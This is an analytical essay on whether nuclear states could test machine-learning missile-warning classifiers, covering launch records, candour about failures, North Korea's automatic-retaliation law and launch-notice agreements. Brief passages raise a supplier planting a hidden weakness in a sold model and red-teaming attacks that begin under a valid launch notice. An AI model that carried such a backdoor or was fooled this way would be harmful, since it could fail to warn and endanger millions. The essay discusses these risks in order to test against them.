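North Korea launches more missiles than Russia's tests would lead one to expect from a small country. *North Korea Missile Launch Activity* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2023, since updated) counts 36 in 2023 and at least 30 in 2024. For 2025 it lists ballistic missile launches on six dates, none of them intercontinental, and cruise missile launches on about six other dates. If North Korean sensors had watched all 36 launches in 2023 and missed none, this would support a detection probability of 92%. But most of those missiles had short or medium ranges, some of the launches were political demonstrations or training, and there is no public evidence that North Korea used the 2023 launches to test warning sensors.

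It is also unclear which sensors would supply the data. North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit in 2023, but missile warning requires constant watch, and the satellite can photograph a place only when passing over it. The country may have radars that can track ballistic missiles, even though public sources do not mention any.

The evidence on North Korea's honesty about failure is mixed. About half of its launches failed up to 1994, against roughly 15% between 2011 and 2023. Engineers could hardly have achieved this if they had hidden every fault from one another. State media also admitted that the first two satellite launches of 2023 had failed. But when a new destroyer capsized at its launch in May 2025, Kim Jong Un called it a criminal act, and the authorities detained several officials. Punishment like that discourages people from reporting faults that nobody else can see. A classifier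 that would miss an attack has this kind of fault because, unlike a crashed rocket, it shows no sign of failure in peacetime.

Public claims about performance deserve caution. In January 2025 North Korea said that a new missile had manoeuvred to evade defences, but South Korean and Japanese sources disputed this. *Nuclear Tracker* (2025), from the Indian research institute CAPSS, reports that state media did not name the weapon launched that October. North Korea's Missile Administration carries out test firings, but it is unclear whether anyone independent checks the results.

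### The 2022 law on automatic retaliation

*DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, an analysis by the South Korean institute IFANS, describes a law on nuclear forces that North Korea's parliament passed unanimously on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike "shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan "decided in advance", according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*.

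Experts quoted in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* read the clause as a response to the threat of a "decapitation" strike, an attack meant to kill the leadership before it can order retaliation. South Korean and American forces have simulated such strikes in joint exercises.

The law is evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to expect, but it is not evidence that North Korea uses machine learning. "Automatically" could mean that officers with sealed orders must fire if they lose contact with Kim. It could also mean a simple electronic trigger, or there may be no mechanism beyond the text of the law. Sealed orders and a trigger would need different tests. For sealed orders, testers would have to find out whether officers could tell an attack on the leadership from a broken telephone line. A trigger would need trials with power cuts and faulty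 sensors.

### Pakistan and India

Pakistan and India both test missiles regularly, but their announcements do not provide a reliable annual count. Pakistan said it had fired a missile with a range of 450 kilometres on 3 May 2025, according to NDTV's *Ballistic Missile Test*. Foundation for Strategic Research's *HCoC Newsletter* (2026) reports that Pakistan tested a longer-range version of an anti-ship ballistic missile on 15 April 2026. The newsletter also lists India's second flight test of a hypersonic anti-ship missile that month. India had fired two short-range Pralay missiles in quick succession on 31 December 2025, according to NDTV. Such paired launches are useful for testing whether software can keep two tracks apart.

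Rivals are an important source on both programmes, but analysts should allow for their motives. For example, the Pakistani institute CISS says a new Indian rail-launched missile is significantly more accurate. The claim may be right, but the institute has no access to India's test-range data, and a more threatening India helps justify Pakistan's own programme.

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said that its air defences had tracked the missile from near its launch point. Two days later India admitted the launch and blamed a technical malfunction, and that August it dismissed three air force officers. The incident suggests that Pakistani radars yield usable data on low-flying missiles, but it provides little evidence about ballistic ones. It also shows that India can acknowledge a serious failure, though it may have done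 so only because the missile had landed in another country. Both countries gathered data on real conventional attacks during four days of fighting in May 2025.

India's testing arrangements are the better documented of the two. Its Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) develops the missiles and runs the main test range, on the coast of Odisha. The armed forces conduct their own trials there before and after a missile enters service, which gives the testing some independence from the developer. India also has a missile-tracking ship and long-range radars built for its missile defence programme. In October 2024 its chief of defence staff launched a framework for evaluating whether military AI is trustworthy, with reliability and robustness among its principles, but the launch isn't evidence that anyone has used the framework to test a warning system.

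An analyst would have to leave more entries open for Pakistan. The army's strategic forces carry out training launches, but public statements about them usually report success without giving measurements. Pakistan has long argued at the United Nations for a ban on autonomous weapons, but that position does not include a method of testing them.

### What Britain, France and China have

Britain launches few missiles, but its engineers can make up for this by drawing on the much longer American flight record. British submarines carry Trident missiles from a stock shared with the United States and test them off Florida, on an American range with American instruments. The radar at Fylingdales is part of the American warning network. Britain has also published rules for dependable military AI.

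Britain is not fully open about its failures. A Trident test went wrong in 2016, and the public learned of it from a newspaper in 2017. The next test, in January 2024, also failed, and a newspaper again reported it before the Ministry of Defence confirmed an "anomaly". An official in Russia or North Korea who kept quiet about a failure would have less reason to fear that the press would reveal it.

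France builds its own missiles and has its own coastal test range and tracking ship. Between 2009 and 2011 it operated two small satellites, called Spirale, that recorded the Earth's infrared background in preparation for a possible warning system. A smaller nuclear power could do the same, since recordings of sunlit clouds and fires would help it measure false alarms before it has its first warning satellite.

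An ally can use an American alert that gives the time and place of a launch to label its own recordings. But the alert does not show what the launch looked like to a sensor, so the ally also needs the unprocessed American data or sensors of its own to train a classifier.

China has no such ally, but it launches many missiles. The Pentagon counted about 135 Chinese ballistic missile launches for testing and training in 2021. If a sensor detected all of them, that would support a detection probability of about 98%, though again mostly for shorter ranges. China also launched long-range missiles over the ocean in 2024 and July 2026. Outsiders don't know how independently China's testers work, so they can conclude from these launches only that China could collect good data.

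### The results

The table below shows the confidence in each entry in brackets. "High" means that physical evidence or several independent sources support it, "medium" means one good source, and "low" means an inference. "Unknown" means there is no evidence either way, and it should not count as a low score.

| Item | Russia | North Korea | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sensors | Satellites and radars, some perhaps not working (high) | Unknown for ballistic missiles (none) | Air-defence radars, ballistic warning unknown (low) | Long-range tracking radars (medium) |
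| Launches to observe | A few of its own long-range missiles a year (high) | 30 or more a year in 2023 and 2024, mostly shorter ranges (high) | Some each year, shorter ranges (medium) | Some each year, various ranges (medium) |
| Instrumented ranges | Yes (high) | Launch sites, instruments unknown (low) | Launch sites, instruments unknown (low) | Yes (high) |
| Computing and simulation | Probably enough (low) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Probably enough (low) |
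| Independent tester | Military trials, independence unknown (low) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Armed forces hold trials on the developer's range (medium) |
| Red teams for warning software | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) |
| Freedom to report failure | Weak (medium) | Mixed, with harsh punishments (low) | Unknown (none) | Some (low) |
| Published guidance on testing military AI | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Unknown (none) | Framework from 2024 (high) |

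The computing entries are guesses based on related work. Russia has run warning software for decades and is upgrading the software in Moscow's missile defence radar. India has a large software industry.

Russia could probably measure how well a classifier detects ordinary launches, but its main weakness may be that bad results don't reach senior leaders. India could do some of the same testing with radar data. For North Korea and Pakistan, the evidence doesn't support a judgment about either country's system as a whole.

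### Why a state might not test

A small state could use a simple rule instead of machine learning, such as raising an alarm whenever radar tracks five missiles heading for the country. This would deal well with the problem of unpredictable models, and the state could argue that it makes most of this checklist unnecessary. But the state would still have to test the sensors, the message links and the crew, and the rule would miss a strike on the leadership that began with one missile.

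A state could also buy or borrow a model. In October 2019 President Putin said that Russia was helping China build a missile-warning system, so such help is possible even in this secretive field. But a model trained on data from the supplier's sensors would receive different data from the buyer's sensors, and the supplier might not reveal what it had trained the model on. The buyer could use shadow operation to measure how often the model raised false alarms, but probably not to find out whether the supplier had deliberately left a weakness in it.

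The most troubling possibility is that leaders accept untested automation because they fear losing their forces, or their lives, before they can respond. This may be rational from their point of view. Suppose that a threat of automatic retaliation lowers the annual chance of a decapitation strike from 3% to 2%, and that leaders consider a nuclear war started by a malfunction as bad as one started by such a strike. Automation is then worth having only if it would start a war by mistake less than once in 100 years on average. By the earlier rule for false alarms, demonstrating this would take about 300 years without a mistake.

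The leaders could get much of the benefit without building anything, because deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. North Korea's law may work that way. The leaders could also keep people in the launch chain. The Soviet Union built a system, nicknamed Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed its leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker would have made the final decision. Podvig titled a September 2026 post "Is the Dead Hand back? Well, it never went away".

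### Launch notices

States can help one another's testers without revealing how their sensors work. The simplest way is to announce launches in advance, which gives testers a label for each event and crews a reason to expect it. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1971 each promised to announce launches that would leave its territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement added a regular system for long-range missiles, which the United States and Russia still follow. India and Pakistan have their own agreement, as do Russia and China.

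Public warnings to pilots and sailors are less useful to testers because they mark a dangerous area for a set period but need not identify the danger as a missile.

The 2002 Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notices to 145 states. It is politically binding, and members upload their notices to a platform run by Austria, according to the Foundation for Strategic Research. Their yearly declarations include the number and general class of missiles launched, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Testers could compare these totals with what their sensors detected. Russia and India belong to the code, but China, Pakistan and North Korea do not. The code sets no firm deadline for notices, does not define precisely which launches they must cover, and leaves out cruise missiles.

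In August 2026 the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile launches, including the class of missile, launch area, time window and planned direction. Foundation for Strategic Research's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) says the call followed China's submarine missile test the month before. The United States complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as "political" and said China's voluntary notices did not commit it to giving more.

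An attacker could use a test notice to disguise the first missiles of an attack. A classifier that had learned to treat every announced launch as harmless might then fail to give a warning. Red teams should therefore include attacks that begin under cover of a valid notice.

### The data centre that was never built

Shared sensor reports would show what happened, whereas notices give only a plan. In June 2000 Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to create a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where American and Russian officers would exchange launch reports in nearly real time. A small precedent was a temporary centre, costing about $8 million, where officers from both countries were to watch launch data together over the change to the year 2000, when people feared computer failures (Government Executive, *U.S., Russia agree to form Y2K early warning center*, 1999). Nextgov's *U.S., Russia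 launch joint missile-warning center* (2000) called that venture a success.

In Public Papers of the Presidents' *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000), the two sides planned to protect their secrets by sending processed reports that would not reveal which sensor had made the detection. For each ballistic missile, they would report the launch time and area, the general class of missile, its direction, and the expected place and time of impact.

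Even such limited data could help testers estimate how many launches their sensors miss. Suppose that in one year American sensors report 90 launches and Russian sensors report 80, and that 72 appear on both lists. The American sensors then caught 72 of the 80 launches on the Russian list, or 90%, and the Russian sensors caught 72 of the 90 on the American list, or 80%. If the two sides miss launches independently, the total is about

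90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

The two lists together contain 98 launches, so about two launches are probably on neither list. The true number could be higher, because a dim missile is hard for both sides to see.

The exchange would have been a limited source of test data. Neither side had to report false detections, so nobody could have compared false-alarm rates. The two sides could volunteer information on falling spacecraft and scientific experiments that might disturb warning equipment, which would have helped with launches like the Norwegian rocket of 1995. But they could use shared information only for the purposes of the agreement, and a lawyer might well conclude that these did not include training a classifier. To be useful to testers, a successor agreement would need a clause allowing such training.

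The centre never opened. The agreement barred construction until the two sides had settled who would be liable for damage. In an older report carried by Fox News (2015), a Pentagon official blamed Russia's insistence that the United States accept this liability and pay taxes on imported equipment. Alberque and colleagues also point to disputes over missile defence and a lack of trust. They conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries have lasted better than broad and intrusive ones.

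With relations as they are, a smaller exchange looks more realistic. National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) suggests that it should someday be possible to share data on other countries' missiles, which would also help to assess missile defences. North Korean launches would suit this well because several countries' sensors can observe them. Comparing lists of detected launches would reveal nothing about the participants' own missiles, though it could reveal gaps in their sensor coverage. Hayes proposes in *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (2026) that nuclear states start by sharing their procedures for handling warning errors. For example, Pakistan or North Korea could adopt a useful check on outgoing messages without disclosing where any of its radars are.
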